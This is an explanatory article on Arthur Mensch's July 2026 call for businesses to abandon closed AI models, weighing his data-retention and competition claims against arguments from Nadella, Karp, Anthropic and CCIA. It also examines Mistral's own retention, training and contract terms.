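# Arthur Mensch's warning to businesses about closed AI models

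## What Arthur Mensch said in July 2026

Arthur Mensch is chief executive and co-founder of Mistral, a Paris company that builds AI models and sells them to businesses and governments. In a LinkedIn post at the start of July 2026, he urged business leaders to give up closed AI models. A closed model stays with its maker, or with a cloud company that the maker licenses, and customers can use it only as a service. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were two of the strongest closed models at the time. Mensch wanted businesses to choose open models instead. Customers can download and run an open model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

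His reasons were about trust. He wrote that companies selling closed models store more and more of their customers' data and learn from it, and that some have used it to go after their most successful customers.

The post was public by 5 July, the date that TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives for The Decoder's article *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*. At the RAISE Summit, which opened in Paris on 8 July, Mensch again argued for open models, but for different reasons.

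### The claims in the post

The warning comes apart into four claims:

1. Providers of closed models increasingly keep their customers' data. In the paraphrase given by The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’*, they are now forcing customers to accept this.
2. As a company connects a model to its internal documents and systems, the provider sees that context and learns from it.
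3. Some labs have a "track record" of pursuing the customers who do best, and they do so "thanks to this information", as The Decoder quotes him.
4. Providers thereby gain "immense leverage" over their customers' businesses.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. A provider might store prompts for a month to catch abuse and never train on them. It might launch a product that competes with a customer's after reading only the trade press. And a business that has built everything on one supplier's model is in a weak position when the price goes up, however carefully the supplier treats customer data. So evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another, though the post presents them as a single story.

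The claim about a track record is the most important and needs the most evidence. It is true only if a lab moved against a successful customer, had information from that customer's use of its model, and was guided by that information. The last condition, which comes from the words "thanks to", is the hardest to show. Mensch gave no example, and TechFeed pointed out that readers cannot check the claim without a named lab or case. The Next Web called the idea that providers use customer information to pick targets an inference for which he offered no evidence.

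His wording was also narrower than some of the coverage. The Next Web's summary attributes a history of pursuing customers to providers in general, but The Decoder quotes him as referring to "some" labs. The quotation is the better guide to his claim. One well-documented case would partly support it, and a provider with a clean history would not refute it.

"Increasingly" matters in the same way. A list of what providers store today would not settle whether they store more than they used to.

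Mensch recommended that companies adopt open models, keep their data in open systems, set their own strict access rules for AI, and build a "training flywheel", his term for steadily improving a company's own AI with data from its staff and users. He wrote of frontier AI, the most capable models at the time, that "if it's not in your hands, it's not going to be your growth".

### On stage in Paris

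The RAISE Summit, a technology conference, ran on 8 and 9 July at the Carrousel du Louvre. The organisers advertised an audience of more than 8,000 senior decision-makers. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, helped organise the summit's *Open Source Track*. Mensch appeared with Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, in a conversation with RAISE's co-founder Henri Delahaye.

The stage lost power partway through, just after Surman had said that with open source "they can't shut the lights off". *RAISE Summit hit by power outage during keynote* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the microphones died and the two men carried on almost in the dark.

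Constantin reports that Mensch argued open models let a business own its AI, fork it (take a copy and develop it separately) and never be at a vendor's mercy. RAISE posted six minutes of the conversation on 20 July as *Who Controls AI?* (2026), but in that clip it is Surman, not Mensch, who talks about forking and owning. Surman said a country can take open technology from a partner it trusts and make it its own, which it cannot do with technology it rents. He added that "sovereignty is not solitude", meaning that nobody has to build everything alone.

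Mensch spent most of his recorded remarks comparing AI with energy. He said that states and companies should think about AI as they do about energy, in terms of security of supply, affordability and sustainability. A country will import some of its AI, he argued, but importing too much makes it dependent, so it should also build and export the technology. He used "leverage" here to mean the bargaining power a country gets from exporting, whereas in the post it means the power a provider holds over its customers.

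Nothing published from the event shows that Mensch repeated the LinkedIn post's charges about data and competition. Neither charge appears in Constantin's report, and nobody in *Who Controls AI?* accuses a provider of keeping customers' data or competing with them. The recording starts mid-sentence, so he may have said something similar earlier in the conversation.

Mensch's argument on stage was about businesses being cut off. A business could fully share that worry and still trust its provider to be honest with its data.

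### Mistral

Mensch founded Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. The founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta's AI research lab, and the company raised €105 million that June, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026). Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The model had about seven billion weights and came under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. The current flagship, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion weights, which Mistral made available for download in October 2026 after a preview earlier that month.

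Mistral has not always been so open. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, recalled that it released several closed models and offered them on Microsoft's cloud after a partnership in 2024, and that critics accused it of abandoning its principles. In 2025 it was still earning money from premium closed models alongside the open ones. The term "open source" is also disputed. Mensch uses it, as many people do, but Mistral, like nearly all such companies, does not publish its training data, and purists say a model without that data does not deserve the term. "Open-weight" is more exact, because customers get the weights.

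*French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, by Landauro and Howcroft for Reuters, reported that by September 2026 Mistral had more than 125 customers and expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. Investors had just put in €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion. This made Mistral one of Europe's most valuable private technology companies, though it was still small next to Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion. Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, according to the company's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026).

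Mistral sells two products that closely fit the advice in the post, so it has an obvious stake in the argument. Studio, on sale since October 2025, lets a company build, test and govern its AI systems. Forge followed in March 2026 and lets a customer train a model on its own documents, code and operating records, then keep adjusting the model as rules and systems change. Mistral's *Introducing Forge* lists Ericsson, the European Space Agency and the chip-equipment maker ASML among the organisations that had already trained models with the company.

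### One request, two models

Much of the dispute is about where a piece of text goes and what happens to it there. For example, a bank loan officer might want a summary of a corporate client's accounts before a credit meeting.

If the bank uses a closed model, its software first combines the officer's instruction, the client's accounts and perhaps the bank's lending rules, which it fetches from internal systems, into a prompt. It sends the prompt through an API, the connection between a customer's software and a provider's model. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the provider's servers have to decrypt it because an ordinary model cannot work on encrypted text.

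The servers then split the text into tokens, pieces of roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word file is about 4,000 tokens. Providers charge for each input and output token. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the summary is complete and the servers send it back.

In the meantime, the client's accounts have been in readable form on machines that the bank does not control. Depending on the contract and the settings, the provider may delete the text as soon as it has sent the answer, or it may store the prompt and the answer for a while to look for misuse or trace faults. Storing them is called data retention, and an agreement not to store them is called zero data retention. If the text is stored, more people could read it, including employees with the right permissions,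 a court that orders the provider to hand it over, or a thief. A contract can bind the employees, but it offers less protection against a court order or theft.

A single request exposes information about one client, but a bank that has connected the model to its files may send thousands of requests a day, with lending rules and internal memos attached. Anyone who could read them all would get a fair picture of how the bank decides whom to lend to, which is the "context" Mensch refers to in his second claim.

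Now suppose the bank has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The software builds the same prompt and the model does the same calculation, but the text stays on those servers. Only the bank's own administrators and anyone who breaks into its systems could read it. The bank decides what to log and for how long. Unless the bank has installed software that reports back, the company that made the model does not know that the request took place. However, the bank has to provide the hardware. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, far more than a single AI chip can hold.

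The protection comes from the bank running the model itself, which open weights allow but do not guarantee. Many companies, including Mistral, offer open-weight models as a hosted service, and a bank that uses one sends its client's accounts to someone else's machines, just as it would with a closed model. The bank can change hosts more easily or bring the model in-house later, but the protection of the data it sends today depends on who runs the server and what they have promised.

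The model doesn't learn from answering in either case, because running a model, which engineers call inference, reads its weights without changing them. (A chatbot usually seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.) Inference is a different operation from training, though Alliancy's *Comment la bataille de l'IA se déplace vers l'infrastructure* (2026), a column by someone who attended RAISE, put their costs on a par.

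Training is what changes the weights. In its basic form the model predicts the next token in a piece of text, the training software measures how wrong the prediction was, and then it adjusts every weight a little:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the error grows as that weight increases, so each adjustment moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model. Fine-tuning continues the process on a finished model with a much smaller set of the user's own examples. The bank could fine-tune its downloaded model on ten thousand old credit memos, for example, producing new weights that only the bank holds.

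The loan officer's request could change a closed model only if the provider kept the text, or something derived from it, and used it in a later round of training. Keeping the text makes that training possible but does not show that it happened.

Mensch's charge about competition hardly depends on providers training models on customer data, because a provider can also learn from its customers without changing a model's weights. A product manager at the provider who notices that banks are spending heavily on credit memos has learned something commercially valuable. This may not even require access to the prompts, since a provider that bills by the token can see from its invoices which customers are growing fastest.

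## The case for owning the models a business runs on

Within a month of Mensch's post, Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Alex Karp, who runs the data-software company Palantir, had also told businesses to keep more of their AI under their own control. The three men stress different points, which together make a stronger argument than any one of their statements.

The argument for ownership is that AI is of limited use to a company until it has the company's context, meaning its documents, rules and past decisions. That context reveals how the company makes money, so whoever stores and studies it can reproduce the company's advantage. On this argument, the company should hold the data, the model and the process that improves the model.

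### From context to copying

AI needs context. A general model can explain what collateral is, but it can't tell a bank's loan officer whether the bank would accept a half-built hotel as collateral unless the software supplies the bank's lending rules and perhaps some similar cases. Nadella concluded in an essay of 12 July that customers "pay for intelligence twice", first with money and then with the knowledge they have to reveal. PPC Land, a trade site for marketers, quotes the essay at length.

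Opting out is difficult as well. Will Wilson, chief executive of the code-debugging company Antithesis, told Semafor that companies have to use the AI labs' products "to stay in the race", and that doing so means sending the labs all of their intellectual property.

It is also mostly true that context reveals how a company makes money, though more so for some companies than others. Documents are only part of that context. Teknofilo's *El CEO de Microsoft lanza una inquietante advertencia sobre la IA* gives the example of an incident manual, which sets out the procedure. Experienced staff also know when to make an exception, which supplier tends to fail and which of two similar problems is more urgent. Nobody may ever have written this down, but employees record some of it for the first time when they correct an AI system's answers. Nadella uses the word "exhaust" for the prompts people write,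 the tools their AI agents use and, above all, these corrections.

Law firms, insurers and investment funds give away more this way than a mining company does, because they have little to sell except their judgement. A mining company would still own its mine even if a provider had read all its memos.

The claim that a provider can reproduce the advantage is a prediction that depends on several conditions. The provider has to keep the material and use it, through its staff or in training, whether or not the contract allows that. The advantage has to survive the move to another company, and the provider has to want the business. Semafor asked whether labs can make more money by helping the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell draft contracts or by drafting the contracts themselves, and nobody knows the answer yet. Nadella did not try to measure how much know-how leaks through corrections, and PPC Land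 pointed out that he cited no research that had.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. The buyer can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Patents partly solve this by letting an inventor disclose an idea without giving it away. Nadella's "Reverse Information Paradox" reverses the problem: the buyer of AI gives away knowledge "just in order to use what they bought". He wants some equivalent of the patent to protect buyers.

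The analogy is imperfect because Arrow's buyer can do anything with the information, while an AI provider may hold it under a contract that forbids any use except answering the request. Companies already show their secrets to auditors and lawyers on similar terms. Nadella's argument is stronger when he says that the seller learns more and more about the customer while the customer finds out very little about what the seller is learning. The provider's promise is worth less if the customer cannot check that it is being kept.

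Between the prompt and the answer, many models produce "reasoning tokens", a kind of working-out. These tokens differ from the customer's text but derive from it, so their status is unclear. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), AI companies have a motive to resolve this ambiguity in their own favour, because they built their industry on the argument that they may transform other people's work through training and own the result. The issue is worth raising with a provider's lawyers, though a motive and an ambiguity do not show that any lab has done so.

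Fear of copying isn't the only reason for a company to own its AI. Suppose an honest provider deletes everything as soon as it has answered. Unless the bank has kept its own record of the loan officer's corrections, they are lost, and the bank will get the same mistakes again next week. If the bank instead collects the corrections and trains its own model on them, the model improves with use. This argument doesn't depend on the provider misusing data, so it is harder to answer than the one about copying. It is still a prediction, because it assumes that the improvement will be worth more than it costs. The best early support for it is a single experiment by the hedge fund Bridgewater, and The Decoder noted that the experiment was not independent.

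### Open data and access rules

Mensch's remedies start with data. A bank usually keeps its records in software it rents from several vendors, perhaps one package for client contacts, another for loan files and a third for staff. Each vendor controls the API that other software uses to read the records in its package. If the bank wants an AI agent (a model that can search its systems and act in them) to use all three packages, any vendor can charge for the connection, slow it down or refuse it. A vendor that sells its own AI product has a reason to do so.

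An open data system removes that veto. The bank keeps the main copy of its records in storage it controls, in a format with a public specification, so any program it authorises can read them. The format is open, but the records stay private. This remedy applies to ordinary software vendors more than to AI labs, and a bank could adopt it and still use a closed model.

The next problem is access, which Mensch regards as a minefield. He argued that AI models are very good at surfacing information that employees were never meant to see, The Next Web reports. Two imaginary employees, Alice and Bob, show how this happens.

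Alice works in the bank's personnel department and has drafted a plan to close the branch where Bob works. She saved it in a shared folder that, through someone's oversight, half the bank can open. For years this sort of oversight did little harm, because Bob didn't know the folder existed and had no reason to look for it. Then the bank installs an agent that can search every folder. Bob asks it what his team should plan for next year, and it finds Alice's draft and summarises it for him.

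The first repair is a fixed rule that the agent searches with the permissions of the person asking. The bank should also correct the permissions on Alice's folder. The software has to apply the rule before the model reads anything. Once the model has read the plan, it may reveal the substance despite an instruction to keep it secret, either in a paraphrase or by refusing to discuss the branch.

Fixed rules don't prevent every leak. Bob may be allowed to see next year's budget, which has no rent for his branch after June, and the shared calendar, which shows his manager meeting an employment lawyer. An agent that puts the two together for him reveals the closure. Or Alice, who is allowed to read her own plan, might ask the agent to write Bob a friendly note turning down his request for new furniture, and the agent might give the closure as the reason.

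For these softer cases the bank can add a second model as a check. Given the draft answer, its recipient and a written policy, this model judges whether the answer would disclose something the recipient should not learn. It can let the answer through, block it or ask a human. It will sometimes let through an improper disclosure or block a harmless answer, so the bank needs fixed rules wherever one mistake would be a disaster, and should use the judging model only for what the rules miss.

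None of this protects the bank from its AI provider. Bob is a colleague, and he would pose the same problem whether the bank's agent ran on a closed model or an open one. Ownership matters because the judging model must read the bank's most sensitive material. If the bank rents that model too, the provider receives the branch plan even when the check works perfectly.

### One correction, followed round the loop

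The "training flywheel" is the most ambitious of the remedies. According to The Next Web, Mensch wants to turn whatever gives a business its edge into AI systems that vendors and competitors cannot replicate.

Say the loan officer's client earned €3 million last year and sold a warehouse for €2 million. The model's summary reports earnings of €5 million. The officer changes the figure to €3 million and adds that the bank counts only income it expects to recur.

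1. The bank's software records the accounts, the instruction, the model's summary and the officer's version.
2. A senior colleague checks the correction. Staff make mistakes too, and a model trained on a bad correction will repeat it in every branch.
3. The software turns the record into a training example, with the accounts and the instruction as the input and the corrected summary as the answer to aim for.
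4. The bank fine-tunes the model on this example together with others like it. One example changes very little. A few thousand, covering insurance payouts and tax refunds as well as warehouses, can teach the model to leave out one-off income in general.
5. The bank tests the new model on corrected files that it kept out of the training, and puts the model to work only if it beats the old one.

The bank's improved model may be too large to run cheaply, so the next stage is distillation. The large model writes summaries for, say, 100,000 old loan files, and the bank throws out the bad ones and trains a much smaller model on the rest. A model with 20 billion weights is a fiftieth of the size of a trillion-weight one and fits on a single AI chip. It will be worse than the large model at most things, but that doesn't matter if the bank only wants it for credit summaries. When the loan officer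 finds and corrects a new kind of mistake in its summaries, the loop begins again.

A bank using a closed model can still record its officers' corrections and build its own tests. But if a provider offers to fine-tune the model for the bank, the new weights stay with the provider or its cloud host. Distillation is harder still, because providers restrict the use of their models' answers to train other models. Nadella finds this "ironic", since the same companies claim fair use when they train on public data and reserve the right to learn from their customers' usage.

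The labs have a reason for the restriction. The Indian Express' *Paying for intelligence twice* recounts that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to improve their own models by distilling Claude. A bank that wants a small model for credit summaries is hardly that kind of rival, but the same clause could apply to it, depending on the wording.

Mensch conceded that "these efforts might seem daunting". He called the change a complete replatforming of a company's IT and said it would alter how the company operates. Chiang's *Why Enterprise AI Deployment Gets Stuck* reports that Mensch's co-founder Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, considers today's models already good enough to be very valuable to companies. In Lacroix's view, "boring plumbing work" on connectors, data formats and permissions holds companies back.

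That seems right for the bank. The officer's correction takes a few seconds, but before it can improve anything, the bank has to move its records, fix years of carelessly set permissions, record corrections in a usable form and hire people who can train and test models. It also has to keep those people, because the lending rules and the models will change.

### Karp and Palantir

Karp makes the case most angrily. He went on CNBC on 1 July to discuss a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia, but spent some 20 minutes attacking the AI industry instead. He called AI prices a "wealth tax" on business and said that customers were "livid" about paying for "tokens that create no value" while handing over their data (Farrell, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview*).

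He claimed to speak for every enterprise in the country, but he names none in Farrell's report. Wilson, who voiced his worries on the record, sounded much calmer. He told Semafor that it was "very uncomfortable" to send so much to a company that might be trying to replace you, but he also said he was not scared of Anthropic and was loving Fable 5.

Karp's two complaints are also hard to reconcile. If the tokens create no value, a business can protect its secrets by cancelling the subscription. The case for ownership depends on closed models being so useful that businesses keep giving them information despite the risk. Karp sides with Mensch, but much of his objection is to the price.

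Palantir had set out its position more carefully the day before, in nine points on X. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* quotes the second as "data retention is your treasure". The slogan refers to customers retaining their data, whereas Mensch complains about providers retaining it. Palantir also attacked "tokenmaxxing", the habit of using as much AI as possible, and asked why token sellers won't charge according to the value they deliver.

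The point closest to Mensch's is "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate". Palantir's reason, as The Decoder quotes it, is that weights are the "distilled form" of an institution's accumulated knowledge, so a business that lets others control them lets its "alpha" migrate to them. (Alpha is investors' slang for returns that beat the market. Palantir uses it for whatever gives a business its edge.)

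This is true of weights that a company has fine-tuned on its own records, which is how the consultancy Artefact reads the point. It fits most companies that use closed models poorly, because they only send prompts and have put nothing into the weights. They are exposed through the prompts that the provider stores.

Palantir sells software that runs on customers' own systems, including those cut off from the internet. Its new product with Nvidia follows the nine points closely. According to theCUBE Research, government agencies use it to train models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Palantir's revenue reached $1.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 93% from a year earlier, and CX Today reports that its chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, partly credited customers' demand for "AI sovereignty".

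But a customer can own its weights and still depend heavily on Palantir. The Next Web's *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* argues that an institution cannot easily leave Palantir once it runs on the company's software. Over concerns about sovereignty, France's foreign intelligence service dropped Palantir for a French rival, and Germany's military has avoided the company.

### Nadella

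Nadella began making this case before the others and is the least hostile to closed models. His first essay, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, appeared on 14 June and drew more than 28 million views on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. Climateerinvest's blog post *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduces a long extract, in which he divides a firm's assets into "human capital", the knowledge and judgement of its people, and "token capital", the AI capability that it builds and owns. He thinks the two reinforce each other through a learning loop much like Mensch's flywheel.

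He also proposed, as a test, that a company should be able to replace its general-purpose model without losing the "company veteran", the expertise its AI systems have built up about the company.

If the bank changes models, it can keep using its documents, recorded corrections and private tests, but not its fine-tuned weights, which are adjustments to one model. It would have to train the new model on the same records. The records are therefore the lasting asset, since the weights need replacing whenever a much better model comes along. Palantir's slogan overstates the value of the weights, although a company that holds them can at least keep working if its supplier disappears.

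In the June essay, Nadella also makes a political prediction that goes beyond Mensch's post. He compares AI with the outsourcing that hollowed out industrial regions while the GDP figures looked fine, and warns of a few models that "eat everything they see". He believes politics would not tolerate an economy in which those models took all the returns. He may be right, but he is describing a future danger, and the comparison with outsourcing doesn't show that it has begun.

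In July, Mensch called for a "trust boundary" around each company's data, corrections, tests and adapted weights. He wants nothing, including the "intelligence exhaust", to cross it without the company's consent. He told companies to write their own tests of what counts as a good answer, train models inside that boundary, and keep the software that directs requests separate from any single model.

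Mensch wants businesses to give up closed models, while Nadella would let them keep using whichever model is best, as long as they own everything around it. Under Nadella's plan, the loan officer's prompt might still go to a closed provider. To protect the client's accounts, the bank would again be relying on the provider's promise to respect the boundary.

Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Microsoft sells this kind of private cloud environment and the software that switches between models. Microsoft has also invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Nadella a less predictable critic of the labs than Mensch or Karp. This gives his warning a little more weight, but not much, since Microsoft can charge for its cloud whichever model a customer picks. PPC Land noted that his July essay came with no change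 to the terms of any Microsoft product.

He speaks of training models inside the "tenant boundary", the customer's walled-off part of a cloud, on machines that belong to a cloud company such as Microsoft. Together AI also owns the machines on which it hosts open-weight models and lets customers adapt them. *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, who was also at the RAISE Summit, describing "almost a stampede" towards open-weight models.

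## The case for closed providers, and Mistral's own interest

Will Wilson is uncomfortable sending Antithesis's intellectual property to AI labs, but he still does it. His company debugs code, which is close to what the labs' own coding tools do, so he has more reason than most customers to fear that a lab will replace him. He has evidently decided that working without the best models would be worse.

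The case for closed providers begins with performance, since the strongest models are closed and Mistral doesn't make any of them. The Decoder wrote that Mensch's arguments were valid but that Mistral can't really compete with GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 on raw performance.

### What a business loses by leaving

Leaving a closed provider makes sense if

p × L > G

Here G is what the business gives up each year by using an open model, including weaker answers and the cost of hardware and staff. L is what it would lose if the provider misused its information, and p is the yearly chance of that happening. Suppose an open model would cost the bank from the earlier examples €4 million a year, and a competitor that knew its lending rules would cost it €40 million. The bank should leave the closed provider only if it thinks the yearly chance of misuse is above 10%.

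Nobody has a good estimate of p. G varies widely from job to job. It may be close to zero for credit summaries, because a modest model can write them, but it could be most of the business for Antithesis, whose competitors can also buy Fable 5.

Leaving may also protect the bank less than it seems to. A lab that wants to sell credit software can hire former loan officers or study the trade through other banks, so it can enter the market even if this bank has never sent it a prompt. The Decoder made a similar point about the Bridgewater experiment, in which an open model trained on the fund's own expert judgements beat the best closed models at analysing financial documents. It argued that OpenAI or Anthropic could buy or generate such data and would then probably lead again. It added that large general models have repeatedly beaten specialised ones on specialist tests, as long as the general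 models' training data covered the subject.

That is a serious objection to the training flywheel, though it is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than others. A lab can buy general expertise in lending but can't easily buy one bank's record of which borrowers it turned down and why.

### Promises

Neither The Decoder's nor The Next Web's report on Mensch's post included a reply from OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's contract is the closest thing to a reply from the company. In an article about the same fear, that labs will take their customers' business, Semafor noted that the labs say they won't and linked to OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms.

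A contract protects customers better than a press statement because they can sue if the provider breaks it. Providers also have a commercial reason to keep their word. A lab that secretly trained on one bank's files might get a slightly better model, but everyone who worked on the training would have to keep quiet, and if the secret came out, every other bank would have a reason to cancel.

This is a good argument against large, deliberate breaches, but a weaker one against small breaches that customers would never notice, such as an employee looking through stored prompts for product ideas. Semafor also thinks the labs have a credibility problem, because they trained their models on internet content without asking permission.

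A provider can keep its promises about data and still enter a customer's market. Anthropic already sells legal software, and it could do so while fully honouring a law firm's contract.

### Mohiuddin's answer

The fullest public reply from a closed provider came before Mensch's post. At a venture-capital event in Hyannis, Massachusetts, in June 2026, someone asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, why businesses should trust Anthropic not to steal their business. Semafor reports that he called it "a fair question", because Anthropic both builds models and sells applications, which are products built on a model for a particular job.

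He answered that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor". Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, and Replit and Cursor are competing coding products from other companies. He said Anthropic was trying to "elevate the floor of what's possible" rather than replace markets.

The idea is that a lab's application can enlarge a market. If Claude Code persuades thousands of companies that AI can write useful software, some of them will buy Cursor instead. Legal software offers some support. Anthropic has launched a product for law firms that competes with the legal AI company Harvey, yet Harvey's president announced that the number of tokens its platform processes had risen fourteenfold in six months. Tokens measure use, though, not profit. An agent that reads a whole case file uses far more of them than a chatbot that answers one question, and Harvey may have to pay for them all.

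Replit and Cursor also survived, but survival is a low standard. Mohiuddin chose two companies that did well, and his examples don't show how much either would have earned without Claude Code. Windsurf, another coding company, lost its access to Anthropic's models in 2025 while Anthropic was building Claude Code.

Unlike these companies, most businesses don't sell software. If a lab launches a tool for credit analysis, a bank's software supplier gets a new competitor, but the bank gets another product to choose from. Semafor worries that labs will eventually open something like their own law firm or architecture practice. Mohiuddin's examples are all about software, so they can't show whether that will happen.

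The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, makes a broader version of his argument. *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025) argues that there are rivals at every level of the industry, from chips to applications, and that a provider that raises prices or falls behind will lose its users to another. It counts at least 94 companies that had developed more than 250 large models since 2018. Few of those models are near the frontier, so the count exaggerates the choice available to Wilson.

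CCIA's argument also depends on open models. CCIA reasons that a provider can't impose restrictive terms because customers could move to an open model running on someone else's machines. If that is right, businesses that stay with closed providers get better treatment partly because other businesses can leave.

### Mensch's commercial interest

The Decoder wrote that Mensch was "arguing his own book", a trader's phrase for recommending what you already own. The Next Web agreed that Mistral profits if businesses accept his view, but said this doesn't make the argument wrong.

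His interest does matter for anything that people have to take on his word. How much it matters depends on how likely he would be to say the same thing if it were false. Take his unsupported charge that some labs use customers' information to go after the most successful ones, and a reader who starts out thinking it 50% likely. Suppose Mensch would make the charge with a probability of 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false, since it helps his sales either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

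(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

so the reader should move from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the charge came from a lab engineer with nothing to gain, who would make it half the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The same formula gives about 91%. The inputs are invented, but the gap between the two answers shows why a seller's bare assertion is weak evidence. It is still not evidence against the claim.

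Mistral's commercial interest is no reason to doubt documented facts. The Next Web points out, in partial support of Mensch, that a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs during a copyright case. The order excluded enterprise customers, and the court later lifted it.

Mohiuddin has an interest too, so his assurance that Anthropic doesn't want to replace anyone deserves the same caution as Mensch's charge. His admission that the question is fair deserves more weight because it doesn't help Anthropic.

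A seller is also likely to leave things out, so a buyer should look most closely at how Mistral treats its own customers, the subject Mensch has least reason to bring up.

### What Mistral stores

Customers can run Mistral's models on their own infrastructure, which fits Mensch's advice. Mistral also runs models for customers on its own servers, where it has to make the same choices as any closed provider.

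Mistral AI keeps prompts and answers from most of its APIs for 30 days to watch for abuse, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). It keeps whatever passes through its Agents API until the customer closes the account, and chats in its assistant until the user deletes them or the account.

That policy doesn't formally apply to personal data processed for a business, which comes under Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026). The addendum also provides for abuse monitoring, so Mistral probably applies the same 30 days, but the only retention period it gives is the duration of the agreement. The bank should ask Mistral to commit to the 30 days in writing.

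A customer can also request zero data retention, but according to Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*, the customer has to give a legitimate reason and Mistral may refuse. Approval covers only "stateless" requests, which the server can answer without keeping the data afterwards. It doesn't cover agents, uploaded files, document libraries or chat, because these have to store data to work. According to Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?*, it isn't available for the chat assistant on any plan, but the basic service for reading scanned documents has it by default.

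The loan officer's request for one summary could therefore qualify. The bank's lending rules can't qualify if it stores them in a library on Mistral's servers for an agent to consult, and those rules are the kind of internal context that Mensch warned about. The Next Web wrote that Mistral offers hosted services that the company says retain no data, but for most of them this is true only if Mistral has approved the customer's request.

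### What Mistral trains on

Mistral's rules on training with customer data vary by plan, and its published accounts of those rules conflict. The table below compares its 2025 privacy policy with three later Mistral pages: *Privacy*, as it stood in May 2026; *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used*, from July; and *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, from November. "On" means Mistral may train on a customer's prompts and answers unless the customer opts out. The first four rows are plans for Mistral's assistant, which the later pages call Vibe.

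| Plan | Privacy policy, Nov 2025 | Documentation, May 2026 | Help centre, July 2026 | Help centre, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | On | On | On | On |
| Pro | On | Off | On | On |
| Team | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Enterprise | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Paid API | Off | Off | Off | Customer may opt out; default unstated |

The November page doesn't name the Team plan. It exempts only Enterprise, so Team gets the same default as everyone else. A small firm that checked in July and found training off would have had to check again to learn this.

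The contract didn't match the documentation either. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the version in force in May in *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*. That version let Mistral train on data from the Pro and Teams plans unless the customer had opted out, although according to the documentation at the time, training was off by default for those customers. It also let Mistral train on material that its automated moderation had flagged.

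Every plan, including Enterprise, makes an exception for feedback. If a summary counts a warehouse sale as income, and the loan officer clicks "thumbs down" and explains the mistake in a comment, Mistral may train on that correction and on the client's accounts. A training flywheel is supposed to keep such corrections inside the bank.

Experimental models are another exception. Mistral may train on what customers send to its "Labs" models, whatever they have chosen for its other products. In May, customers could prevent this by activating zero data retention, according to the clause that ConductAtlas quotes. In August, Mistral extended the training rule to preview models, and its documentation now excludes both Labs and preview models from zero data retention. A bank that wants to test a new model early could use made-up account data.

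Even when customers run Mistral's software on their own servers, its terms let it turn data about their usage and billing into aggregated or anonymous statistics and use these to "create new Mistral AI Products". Mistral could learn from such statistics that banks are spending heavily on credit summaries, but it shouldn't be able to learn how any one bank decides whom to lend to. Someone who only downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives Mistral a username and an email address.

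Two recent changes to the contract weakened customers' position. Until September 2026, a customer could object to an important change and stay on the old terms for up to a year. Now, ConductAtlas reports, a customer who rejects most kinds of update must stop using the service before the update takes effect. The contract caps what a customer can recover at the fees it paid over the previous twelve months. ConductAtlas reports that in August Mistral removed an exception to this cap for breaches of confidentiality. If so, a bank that pays €200,000 a year could recover no more than about that much if Mistral leaked the bank's lending rules, unless another exception or the law gave it more. ConductAtlas generates its summaries by machine, so the bank's lawyers should read the clauses themselves.

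A customer who rents Mistral's models therefore relies on Mistral's promises and has to watch the settings, much as it would with OpenAI. None of this shows that Mistral has misused anyone's data.

### Licences, products and engineers

Mistral's models also come under different licences. According to a table in the encyclopedia article *Mistral AI*, in 2024 anyone could download Mistral Large 2 and use it for research, but a business needed a separate commercial licence. Pixtral, a smaller model, was free for any use, while Ministral 3B was proprietary. Glover's company profile, also titled *Mistral AI* and updated in March 2026, still describes a mixture of commercial and open models, so the bank has to check the licence of the particular model it wants.

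The dispute over Mistral's unpublished training data is about whether its models can be checked, as well as whether they count as "open source". When Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025) argued that nobody can properly evaluate a model or test its legal compliance without documentation of its training data. A bank that holds the weights can control what happens to its own data, but it can't find out whose data Mistral used to train the model.

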